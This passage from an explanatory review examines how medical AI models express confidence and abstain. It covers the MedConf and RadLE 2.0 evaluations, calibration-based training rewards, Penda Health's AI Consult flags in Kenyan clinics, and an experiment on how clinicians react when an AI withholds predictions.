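| Stomach pain, nausea, slight fever | 98%, appendicitis, surgery at once | 30%, asks about diarrhea |
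| Watery diarrhea about five times a day | 95%, urinary tract infection | 60%, asks whether anyone else is sick |
| Wife and daughter fell ill after the same restaurant lunch | n/a | 90%, acute gastroenteritis |

If the model's confidence is unreliable, learning that the patient has diarrhea changes the diagnosis but barely changes the confidence. By the time the patient mentioned it, they would already have been on the way to surgery. A reliable model would report low confidence without that fact, prompting a question whose answer points to a different disease.

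### Scores based on evidence

Across the two models and three datasets, MedConf reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80, which was 0.02 to 0.11 above the best rival method in every comparison. Even at 0.80, many wrong diagnoses receive higher confidence than right ones. MedConf's correlation with accuracy was always at least 0.94, but GPT-4.1's directly stated confidence matched or exceeded MedConf's correlation on all three datasets. MedConf's advantage therefore lies mainly in distinguishing right from wrong diagnoses in individual cases.

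MedConf's score was also steadier when the patient repeated something. The researchers added one or two exchanges that only reworded earlier information, which should leave confidence unchanged. In a typical case, the confidence that models stated directly varied nearly four times as much as MedConf's score. A doctor could easily mistake such a shift for a response to new evidence.

The team tested whether better confidence leads to better questions by having a model interview simulated patients until its confidence passed a threshold and then make a diagnosis.

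| Confidence method | Average utterances per consultation | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Share of the most frequent answer | 18.0 | 30% |
| Confidence stated directly | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

When confidence was measured from token probabilities, the model became confident too soon and stopped asking questions. MedConf matched the accuracy of directly stated confidence in about seven fewer utterances, but nearly two-thirds of the diagnoses were still wrong. The result also depends on the threshold set for each method, since a stricter threshold for token probabilities would have kept the model asking questions for longer.

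These methods differ in how much computation they need. Token probabilities come with the answer and need almost no extra computation, but many commercial models do not provide them. Repeated sampling multiplies the computation by the number of answers, which was 15 in the appendicitis example. MedConf needs a medical library, a search and several further steps for each score, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may limit its use in real time.

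Another weakness of MedConf is that it checks the patient's findings only against the proposed diagnosis. If the findings fit two diseases equally well, it could assign high confidence to the wrong one without identifying the fact that would distinguish them.

BODHI, another approach, has the model list the gaps in its information and ask questions before it answers. A doctor or patient can act on a question more easily than on a percentage. But this depends on the model noticing those gaps, which the models in *AbstentionBench* often failed to do.

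### Training with the evidence removed

Developers can also train a model on examples in which evidence is missing. *Just how sure are you?* applied this method to questions about medical images. Each question had four versions, which combined either the real image or a black one with either the original answer options or changed ones. Before training, a model shown a black image in place of an eye photograph described "a fundus photograph of the retina" and diagnosed optic neuritis.

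The model answered each version ten times, which gave an estimate of how often it was right with the real image and with a black one. Training then rewarded it for changing its confidence by the same amount as its accuracy changed. If it was right nine times out of ten with the real image and three times out of ten with the black one, its confidence should be 60 points lower for the black one. If accuracy stayed the same, perhaps because the wording revealed the answer, confidence should stay the same.

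Training raised the AUROC of the model MedGemma from 0.63 to 0.93 on test questions similar to the training data. Its average confidence fell from 83% to 72% for right answers and from 76% to 32% for wrong ones. Without the part of the training that compared the versions, the AUROC reached only 0.74, so practice with missing evidence seems to account for much of the gain.

Most of the method's extra computation happens before deployment. The model generated 160,000 answers, ten for each of four versions of 4,000 questions, and training took about three hours on one graphics processor. After that, each confidence figure required one answer, compared with five for the rival method SteerConf.

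The models were small, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, the questions were multiple-choice, and the main tests used intact images. These tests show that training with black images improves confidence on ordinary questions, but they don't show that the model would detect a missing blood test or an omitted drug.

On the hardest questions, the trained model mostly learned to answer less often. In a simulation where an assistant gave a recommendation only when its confidence was high enough, MedGemma's wrong recommendations fell from 76 to 25 per 100 patients. But its confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (its AUROC was close to 0.5), so it would have withheld both at about the same rate, and its right recommendations would have fallen from about 24 to about 8. On easier questions like those it had trained on, it made 74 recommendations per 100 patients, and 71 were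 right.

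## Radiology models allowed to answer "I don't know": the RadLE 2.0 test

A radiologist who cannot interpret a scan can ask a colleague or order another scan. Either step takes time, but a confident wrong report can harm the patient more than the delay. Most tests of AI models give zero points for both a withheld answer and a wrong one. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India developed RadLE 2.0, short for "Radiology's Last Exam", which lets a model answer "I don't know" without losing points and deducts points for confident mistakes.

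### The first version

The lab released the first version in September 2025. It had 50 difficult cases (CT scans, MRI scans and ordinary X-rays) and measured only accuracy. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, added results for a new Google model two months later:

| Group or model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% |
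| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, web version | 51% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, average of three runs with more reasoning | 57% |

The web version beat the trainees by three cases out of 50. The three longer runs scored 29.5, 26 and 30, so the same model can vary by more than that between runs. But the improvement over GPT-5 is too large for this variation to explain.

In one case, GPT-5 missed an acute appendicitis. Its written reasoning went back and forth between two forms of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another, then moved to Crohn disease, and finally settled, hesitantly and wrongly, on small bowel intussusception. Datta and colleagues treat this hesitation as a weakness, which it was in a test of accuracy, but it would have usefully warned a doctor that the diagnosis might be wrong. RadLE 2.0 lets a model report such doubt.

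### Scores on the second version

RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases. For each one, a model gives a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". The lab tested 16 models and a panel of radiologists, and ranked them on three indices. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a news report on the test, names a different leading model for each:

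| Index | What it measures | Best model | Comparison with radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadLE-C, the main index | Accuracy weighted by confidence | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 758 of 2,000 points, against 988.7 |
| RadLE-A | Accuracy alone | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | Nearly level |
| RadLE-H | Readiness to hand cases over to a person | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | n/a |

Gemini 3 Pro was almost as accurate as the radiologists but finished at least 230 points behind them on the main index. Most of that difference must come from its confidence in its answers. With 2,000 points for 200 cases, a right answer at full confidence presumably earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The model could therefore gain 230 points by replacing 23 fully confident wrong answers with "I don't know", without diagnosing any more cases correctly.

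The handover index combines how reliable a model's own answers are, what share of cases it answers (its coverage), and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. A model cannot do well on all three by handing over every case or by answering every case.

These rankings cover the models available in mid-2026. They may soon change, because the lab plans to add new models as they appear and the best accuracy on the first version of the test almost doubled in two months.

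### How often high confidence was wrong

The main index does not show how often a model's high confidence was misplaced. Claude Fable 5 could have reached about 758 points with 76 right answers at full confidence and 124 refusals, or with 138 right and 62 wrong answers at full confidence and no refusals. A doctor could rely on every diagnosis in the first case, but nearly a third of the diagnoses in the second would be confidently wrong. The score shows only that the model made no more than 62 fully confident errors.

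The Decoder reports that several leading commercial models made many highly confident misdiagnoses, but it gives no error rate for high-confidence answers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models trained for medicine did worse. They tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. According to the lab, several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often.

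Other tests have had similar results. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which examines stated confidence on brain MRI scans, cites audits in which models answered almost every question and averaged 82% to 97% confidence in their wrong answers.

Radiologists are a demanding but imperfect comparison, since the panel earned less than half of the available points. In *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success*, the Israeli news site ynet (2026) reports on a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in which professionals correctly diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-rays while remaining very confident. Anyone who answered every RadLE 2.0 case with full confidence at that accuracy would score about −520 points. The panel's score of almost 1,000 suggests that its members either recognized many more diagnoses or held back on the cases they could not solve.

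### What the scoring rewards

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right about a case. If it stakes *s* points, which it wins if it is right and loses if it is wrong, its expected score is:

$$p \cdot s - (1 - p) \cdot s = s(2p - 1)$$

When *p* is above one half, the expression in brackets is positive, so raising the stake raises the expected score. When *p* is below one half, any stake loses points on average. The best policy is therefore to claim full confidence when the diagnosis is more likely right than wrong, answer "I don't know" otherwise, and never use the levels in between.

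The Decoder describes equal gains and losses only for high confidence, so this result applies to RadLE 2.0 only if the lower levels follow the same pattern. The lab could avoid the problem by making the loss grow faster than the gain as confidence rises. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and result, is one way to do this. The table compares equal gains and losses with the Brier score, converted to a similar scale on which an answer given with 50% confidence scores zero whether it is right or wrong. All the point values are made up.

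| Stated confidence | Equal stakes: right / wrong | Expected if *p* = 60% | Expected if *p* = 90% | Brier-based: right / wrong | Expected if *p* = 60% | Expected if *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +2.5 / −2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | +3.6 / −4.4 | **0.4** | 2.8 |
| 70% | +5 / −5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | +6.4 / −9.6 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| 80% | +7.5 / −7.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 | +8.4 / −15.6 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| 90% | +10 / −10 | **2.0** | **8.0** | +9.6 / −22.4 | −3.2 | **6.4** |

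With equal stakes, a model does best by stating 90% confidence whether its chance of being right is 60% or 90%. With the Brier-based points, it does best by stating its actual chance in each case.

The difference could change a ranking. For example, two models with the same diagnostic ability might each have a 90% chance of being right on 100 cases, a 60% chance on another 60, and a 20% chance on the last 40. Both answer "I don't know" to the last 40. The cautious model stakes 10 points on each of the 90% cases and 2.5 on each of the 60% cases, while the bold model stakes 10 on each of them. If a right answer gains the points staked and a wrong one loses them, the cautious model can expect 830 points and the bold one 920. But the bold model would make about 34 errors at full confidence, compared with about 10 for the cautious one. A hospital that bought the higher-scoring model would get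 the one whose stated confidence is less useful to its doctors.

Equal stakes also make a diagnosis worth giving once it is just over 50% likely to be right, which is a low threshold for medicine. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses *L* points, a model should answer only when *p*, its probability of being right, is above *L*/(1 + *L*). A three-point penalty sets the threshold at 75%, and a nine-point penalty sets it at 90%. No single penalty suits every case, because misdiagnosing a sprained ankle does much less harm than missing a tumor.

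Even so, a model that can identify which of its answers are more likely right than wrong can detect some of its own errors, and RadLE 2.0 rewards this ability, unlike tests that measure only accuracy.

### Why models guess

On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, "I don't know" never scores higher than a guess. If a model has a 5% chance of being right on each of 200 cases, guessing earns it ten points on average, despite about 190 wrong diagnoses, and abstaining earns it none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that such tests reward guessing and so help to explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. Developers compare their models on these tests and keep the changes that raise the scores. The paper proposes that tests penalize errors and tell the model in advance how confident it should be to answer. The first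 version of RadLE was the kind of test the paper criticizes.

The RadLE 2.0 results fit this argument, but they also fit another explanation. Many models guessed even though the test let them abstain and deducted points for confident errors. They may have learned to guess from earlier training and tests, or they may have been unable to tell which of their answers were wrong, in which case no penalty would help them choose which to withhold. Researchers could test which explanation is right by stating the penalty in the prompt and raising it step by step. If a model answered fewer cases as the penalty rose, and the answers it dropped were mostly wrong, it could already detect its errors and had lacked only an incentive to abstain. If it dropped right and wrong answers alike, as MedGemma did on the hardest questions in the last section, changing the scoring would make it answer less often without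 making its remaining answers more accurate.

Accuracy tests also do not push every developer in the same direction. The Decoder reports that Meta cut Muse Spark 1.1's rate of false statements by almost half, because the model more often declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. xAI's Grok 4.5 has more knowledge than its predecessor, but its rate of false statements rose significantly because it is also more confident in its wrong answers. Both companies face the same public rankings, so the difference probably reflects their own training choices. Grok's result also suggests that more knowledge does not reliably reduce overconfidence.

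A penalty for errors discourages some answers that would have been right. A hospital might prefer a model that offers a doubtful suggestion for a specialist to check over one that offers nothing, provided the specialist can recognize a bad suggestion. A suggestion with an accurate, low confidence attached would serve this hospital better than a guess or a refusal, but scoring that deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one discourages models from giving it.

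### Training with calibration rewards

Developers can build the same incentives into training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing for the same reason as an accuracy test. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* as well and subtracted the squared gap between *q* and the result *z*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

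$$\text{reward} = z - (q - z)^2$$

If a model states confidence *q* in an answer that has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The penalty, (*q* − *p*)², is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gains by choosing the most likely answer and cannot benefit from deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. On text questions, this training improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

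*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* applies a related idea to models that write reports on scans. Its method, ConRad, bases the reward on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. In the basic form of this rule, a model that states confidence *q* receives ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. For a statement with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is −0.67 if the model states 60% confidence, −0.98 if it states 90% and −1.85 if it states 99%. A logarithmic reward discourages near-certainty much more strongly than the Brier score does, because its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

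ConRad substantially improved calibration and outperformed competing methods. Its confidence in whole reports agreed well with clinicians' judgment, which suggests that it distinguished better reports from worse ones rather than only being calibrated on average. ConRad can also rate its confidence in single statements, so a radiologist could go straight to the sentences with low confidence. This is more useful than refusing the whole case, because the doctor keeps the parts that are probably right.

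In theory, rewards like these guarantee perfect calibration, but only if the model earns the highest possible reward on cases like those it will later be used on. Training may fall well short of that, as in the experiment by Wang, Luo and colleagues, where calibration improved but error detection did not.

### Difficulty or missing information

A radiologist may be unable to diagnose a scan because the disease is rare and hard to recognize, or because the scan lacks the information needed. A more experienced colleague could help with the first problem, but the second requires another image, a test or more of the patient's history. RadLE 2.0 gives zero points for "I don't know" either way, and a model does not have to say which problem applies. The lab also chose its cases for their difficulty and has a correct diagnosis for each. A high handover score is therefore evidence that a model can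 recognize a hard case, but not that it notices when information is missing.

To tell the two apart, researchers would have to remove information from each case, as in the tests in the last section. If a model answers the complete case correctly but abstains once the decisive view or clinical detail is removed, it is abstaining because that information is missing.

*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested an extreme version of this. Four small open models answered questions about mammograms and could choose "none of the above". The study then replaced the mammogram with a blank image or an unrelated photograph, or removed it entirely, so any answer about the patient's breast was a guess.

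When asked how suspicious the mammogram looked, InternVL and Qwen chose "none of the above" in 75–100% of these cases. Lingshu did so for the unrelated photograph, but not for the blank or missing image. MedGemma, which Google trained for medical use, almost never did. In all of these cases the entire mammogram was missing, and a single absent view or an earlier scan that nobody attached would be much harder to notice.

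The models' confidence in these abstentions was no more consistent. Qwen chose "none of the above" with almost 100% confidence, while InternVL's confidence in the same choice was close to zero when it had no image. The paper interprets InternVL's low confidence as a sign that the model fell back on the option instead of deliberately choosing it. A reader who ignored all low-confidence answers would have thrown out InternVL's correct refusals.

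An unfamiliar image differs from an incomplete one because it may contain everything the diagnosis requires. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an example in which the developer showed its model, which drafts radiology reports, the X-ray of a hand that Wilhelm Röntgen took in 1895. The model had all the information it needed and correctly answered an unusual question about the picture with a confidence of 0.76, compared with 0.80 or more on ordinary cases. Confidence was lower, as it should be for an unfamiliar image, but a drop of about 0.04 in one hand-picked example is too small for a doctor to notice.

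When a model answers "I don't know" without giving a reason, the user has to decide what to do next. A radiologist can look at the scan and judge whether it needs a more experienced reader or a better image. But The Decoder notes that more and more people upload their own X-rays and MRI scans to chatbots, and a patient who gets this answer at home can't tell whether they need another doctor or another scan.

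## Warning flags in Kenyan primary care: AI Consult

AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, uses a language model to check the visit record while the clinician is still writing it, but does not make the diagnosis. It marks the record green, yellow or red. Unlike a bare "I don't know", each flag comes with a reason and a suggested action, such as ordering a swab.

Penda's 16 clinics handle over 1,000 visits a day. Most of their clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and see patients of every age with almost any complaint. The first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, ran only when a clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes and evaluates the second version, which runs by itself.

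### When the tool runs and what the colors mean

The record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medications. When the clinician leaves one of these fields, the software sends everything written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions that include local guidelines and examples of each color. The reply takes under three seconds on average. Penda had considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

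Green appears as a checkmark and means the model found no concern. Yellow is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can leave the record unchanged.

Red stands for a high probability of harm or a high severity, so the color alone does not show how likely harm is. A likely moderate error and an unlikely fatal one could both be red. The model has no numerical threshold to adjust, so Penda changed how often each color appeared by rewriting the definitions and examples in the instructions.

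Missing vital signs trigger a red flag. At first, gaps in the patient's history did too. Penda thought the requests for more history were reasonable, but meeting them all would have changed its clinicians' note-taking too drastically, so it relaxed the standard. It also stopped the model from suggesting tests that the clinics could not do. A green mark on the history means that the notes are good enough for a busy clinic, though more information might still help.

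### Missing facts and doubtful decisions

Some flags prompt the clinician to obtain a fact, and others to reconsider a decision based on facts already in the record. The heart examination in the table comes from a radio station's report, WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), and the other cases come from Korom and colleagues.

| Patient | Flag | Problem | Clinician's response |
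|---|---|---|---|
| Baby with loose stools | Yellow | Missing history: how often and how much | Added both |
| Adult with vaginal itching and discharge | Yellow | Missing test: a swab | Ordered it |
| Baby with a fever, stuffy nose and fast heartbeat | Yellow | Missing examination: the heart | Listened and heard a sign of a heart defect |
| Child with vomiting and a low blood count | Red | Anemia absent from the diagnosis | Added iron deficiency anemia |
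| Child with diarrhea and no parasites found | Red | Unnecessary antibiotic | Removed the prescription |

The clinician who examined the baby's heart told WEMU that she would otherwise have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the defect. The anemia flag is more like INTERNIST-1's list of unexplained findings, because the blood result was already in the record and the diagnosis did not account for it. These cases were selected because they were successes, so they don't show how often a flag is useful.

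### The 2025 study

Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult from January 30 to April 18, 2025. For the other half, the software hid the model's flags and stored them for comparison. The paper reports 39,849 visits, but its two groups, of 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. Subtracting the 1,166 excluded visits from the 40,745 with consent also gives 39,579, so 39,849 is probably a mistake.

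A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main period, which began on March 1. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions.

| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
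|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

AI Consult prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits, but about half of the visits still had a treatment error. Its effect on tests was the smallest and least certain.

Two physicians rated about a quarter of the visits, and they often disagreed about whether there was an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since they did not know who had the tool, their disagreement should add noise without favoring either group.

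OpenAI made the model, paid for the study, selected the physicians, took part in the analysis and employs several of the authors. This involvement made an independent trial more important, although blind rating and the release of the analysis code limit how far OpenAI could have influenced the results.

The study did not show that patients recovered better when their clinicians had AI Consult. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of these patients did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients responded.

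### Red flags that clinicians left in place

When a clinician changes the record after a red flag, AI Consult checks it again and usually returns yellow or green if the change solved the problem. Penda tracked the share of visits in which at least one field's last check was still red. This share began at 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the flags made almost no difference at first.

Some clinicians had not seen the flags in time because the system was slow. Others completed the record after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians to write during the visit, and appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool. It also told each clinician their rate of unresolved red flags and how it compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red flag fell to 20% in the group with AI Consult and stayed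 at 40% in the comparison group.

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were only 6% and 4%, neither clearly different from zero. They grew after these changes, but Penda introduced the coaching and the faster software too close together for the study to separate their effects. The clinicians who left the most flags unresolved improved at first but then slipped back despite the coaching.

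An infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after a visit in the first month. The model had produced several red flags recommending oxygen and a recheck of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not determine whether the clinician saw them.

Clinicians with AI Consult also began to avoid red flags before any appeared. The share of visits in which any field was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%, but stayed at 45–50% in the other group. The share also fell for the history fields alone, so the drop can't be explained only by better histories making the diagnosis less likely to be red on its first check. Clinicians had apparently learned to ask more, or at least to write more, without a prompt.

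The length of their notes is weaker evidence because it includes text they added after a flag. A typical note grew from 500 to 600 characters in the group with AI Consult and from 400 to 490 in the group without it. One clinician thought better note-taking was spreading to colleagues without the tool. The extra work lengthened the typical consultation, which lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it.

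### How often the colors were wrong

Korom and colleagues did not check each flag against the error it described. They did compare the physicians' ratings with the final color for each part of the visit, including the colors hidden from clinicians without the tool:

| Part of the visit | Errors when the last check was red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
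| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

For history, diagnosis and treatment, the colors separated better records from worse ones. But the physicians still found an error in a fifth of the diagnoses and a third of the treatments marked green. The widths of the confidence intervals imply that roughly 16% of visits with a diagnostic error ended in red, 55% in yellow and 28% in green. Most of these errors therefore had either a yellow flag, which the clinician was free to ignore, or no flag.

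For tests, the color gave no information about whether the physicians would find an error. Few visits ended with a red flag for tests, so the error rate for red is uncertain, but yellow and green each cover hundreds of visits and their error rates barely differ. Disagreement between the physicians does not explain this, because they agreed slightly more about tests than about diagnoses. The test ratings also count unnecessary tests as errors, which may hide some success in detecting missing ones. The physicians found fewer missing tests in the group with AI Consult. Still, a clinician could not take a green mark as evidence that the patient had received the right tests.

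The table does not give a rate of false flags, because a red flag that prompted a correction no longer appears as red, and a record rated 3 may still contain a smaller fault that the model detected. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the responses they rated, but they rated only one in eight responses.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) provides better evidence from a later randomized trial. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red flags and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 72%. The panel did not review a matching sample of green marks, so the trial does not show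 how often the model missed an error.

Bad advice can also influence care. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, before the colored flags existed. The model made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. By comparison, the tool helped clinicians fully remove a risk from their own notes in 118 visits. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the newer version caused harm, but they relied on 12 safety reports from staff, which could easily miss harm that nobody noticed.

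### Unwritten and undone examinations

AI Consult cannot distinguish an examination that a clinician skipped from one they did but failed to record. If a child's chest examination is missing from the notes, responding to the flag takes a few seconds of typing when the clinician has already listened, but otherwise the flag could prompt an examination that reveals pneumonia. AI Consult also cannot detect a false record, so a clinician who types "chest clear" without using a stethoscope could get a green mark. Pressure to reduce unresolved flags might encourage this.

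AI Consult cannot check information that nobody entered. In three of the 12 safety reports, it could not have changed the outcome because the clinician had not recorded the necessary detail or the patient had left early.

The physicians who rated the visits also had only the record, so the 32% reduction in history and examination errors could reflect more careful questions, more complete notes, or both. A canceled antibiotic is firmer evidence, because the prescription is part of the patient's care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a different tool in Nigeria using on-site physicians and laboratory tests, which do not depend on the clinician's notes.

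### The randomized trial

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues ran at all 16 clinics from April 22 to July 16, 2025. In it, 52 clinical officers used AI Consult and 51 worked without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

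Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval was 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. WEMU reports the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures, without mentioning that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI Consult.

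The family physicians rated diagnoses, treatment plans and notes as better in the group with the tool. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a news release from NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research center involved in the trial, describes these ratings as better decisions. The evidence from specific decisions is more mixed, with no significant difference in correct antibiotic use in patients with fever, malaria prescriptions or treatment for high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

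The trial may have underestimated what the flags can do. Penda offered no extra incentives to follow them this time, and clinicians often did not. The trial also began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some clinicians without AI Consult had probably used it before and may have kept habits they learned from it.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit, because its planners had expected the tool to halve treatment failures. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The team decided not to extend the original trial.

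## What clinicians do when the AI withholds its prediction

AI Consult gave clinicians in Nairobi a color for every part of the record. When a system abstains instead, clinicians learn only that it has no answer. In a survey experiment with 259 clinicians in nine US states, withholding wrong predictions prevented most of the diagnostic errors those predictions caused, but clinicians who knew about the abstention missed more treatments than they had without any AI. The experiment tested designers' usual assumption that clinicians decide after an abstention as they would have without the system.

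### The experiment

The participants, mostly physicians at university hospitals, judged written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot keep oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. The cases came from 45 real patients and included the history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as causes, chose treatments and rated the difficulty of the case. A patient could have any combination of the three diseases, or none. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record, and their average judgment counted as the right diagnosis.

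Each clinician saw nine cases, the first three without AI. In the other six, a model gave each disease a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more meant that the disease was probably present. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw a version that withheld some scores and displayed a message that the model deferred to them. The message meant that the model might or might not have rated the disease as present, and that the clinicians should make their own assessment. They had to answer a question about the message correctly before they could continue.

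The model made 135 predictions, three for each patient. The researchers chose 28 to withhold, which involved 23 of the patients. These 28 had an average accuracy of 10%. Both groups saw the other 107, which had an average accuracy of 91%. A clinician might therefore see scores for heart failure and COPD but none for pneumonia.

The researchers knew the right diagnoses and chose by hand which predictions to withhold. No real system could choose so well, because it would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. But choosing by hand let the researchers study the clinicians' reaction separately. If an algorithm had chosen and the clinicians had then done badly, the researchers could not have told whether the algorithm chose poorly or the clinicians reacted badly to the abstention.

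### Fewer needless treatments, but not fewer missed ones

The table covers only the 28 conditions whose predictions one group saw and the other did not.

| Result | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatments, among patients who did not need them | 40% | 55% | 41% |
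| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to its level without AI and eliminated nearly all the extra needless treatments. But clinicians missed as many treatments when the model abstained as when it gave them mostly wrong predictions.

Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% without AI to 46% when the AI abstained, but only the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. The study's abstract gives relative increases of 18% for missed diagnoses and 35% for missed treatments. In absolute terms, clinicians missed 7 more diagnoses per 100 patients who had the disease and 11 more treatments per 100 who needed one.

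*OmniMed-Jev* cites the experiment as showing that clinicians miss more diagnoses and treatments when the AI abstains, but does not mention that the increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance. Abstention may still have affected diagnosis. The researchers designed the study to detect a 10% fall in accuracy, so it could easily have failed to confirm a smaller change that affected only patients with the disease.

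The treatment figures are also slightly inconsistent. Error rates of 41% and 42% when the AI abstained imply that about 58% of decisions were correct, not the reported 55%. The researchers apparently estimated each rate with a separate statistical model, so small differences between them deserve little weight.

On the 107 conditions with visible predictions, correct treatment decisions rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the group with abstention. Combining these with the conditions where the model abstained, weighted by the number of conditions in each set, gives an overall accuracy of roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with abstention. By this rough estimate, abstention worked best overall, but it left patients worse off if they needed treatment for a condition the model had skipped.

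### Three possible explanations

The researchers suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent. The comprehension question makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because a clinician can choose the right definition from a list and still make this mistake when judging a patient.

When the AI abstained on pneumonia, needless treatments stayed at about 40%, their level without AI. They should have fallen if clinicians read the abstention as "no pneumonia", because clinicians would then have treated fewer patients whether or not they had the disease. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% under abstention and needless ones from 38% to 42%. This looks more like worse judgment in general than a consistent reading of abstention as "no pneumonia". The evidence is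 weak, however, because the confidence intervals are wide and needless diagnoses, unlike needless treatments, did fall slightly.

Among the 78 clinicians who had used such a tool before, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%. They may have better understood what an abstention meant, but they were also older than the other clinicians and more likely to be men and physicians. The researchers did not test whether the two groups differed significantly. Medical training alone probably does not explain the result, since missed treatments rose by about as much among physicians (11 points) as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points).

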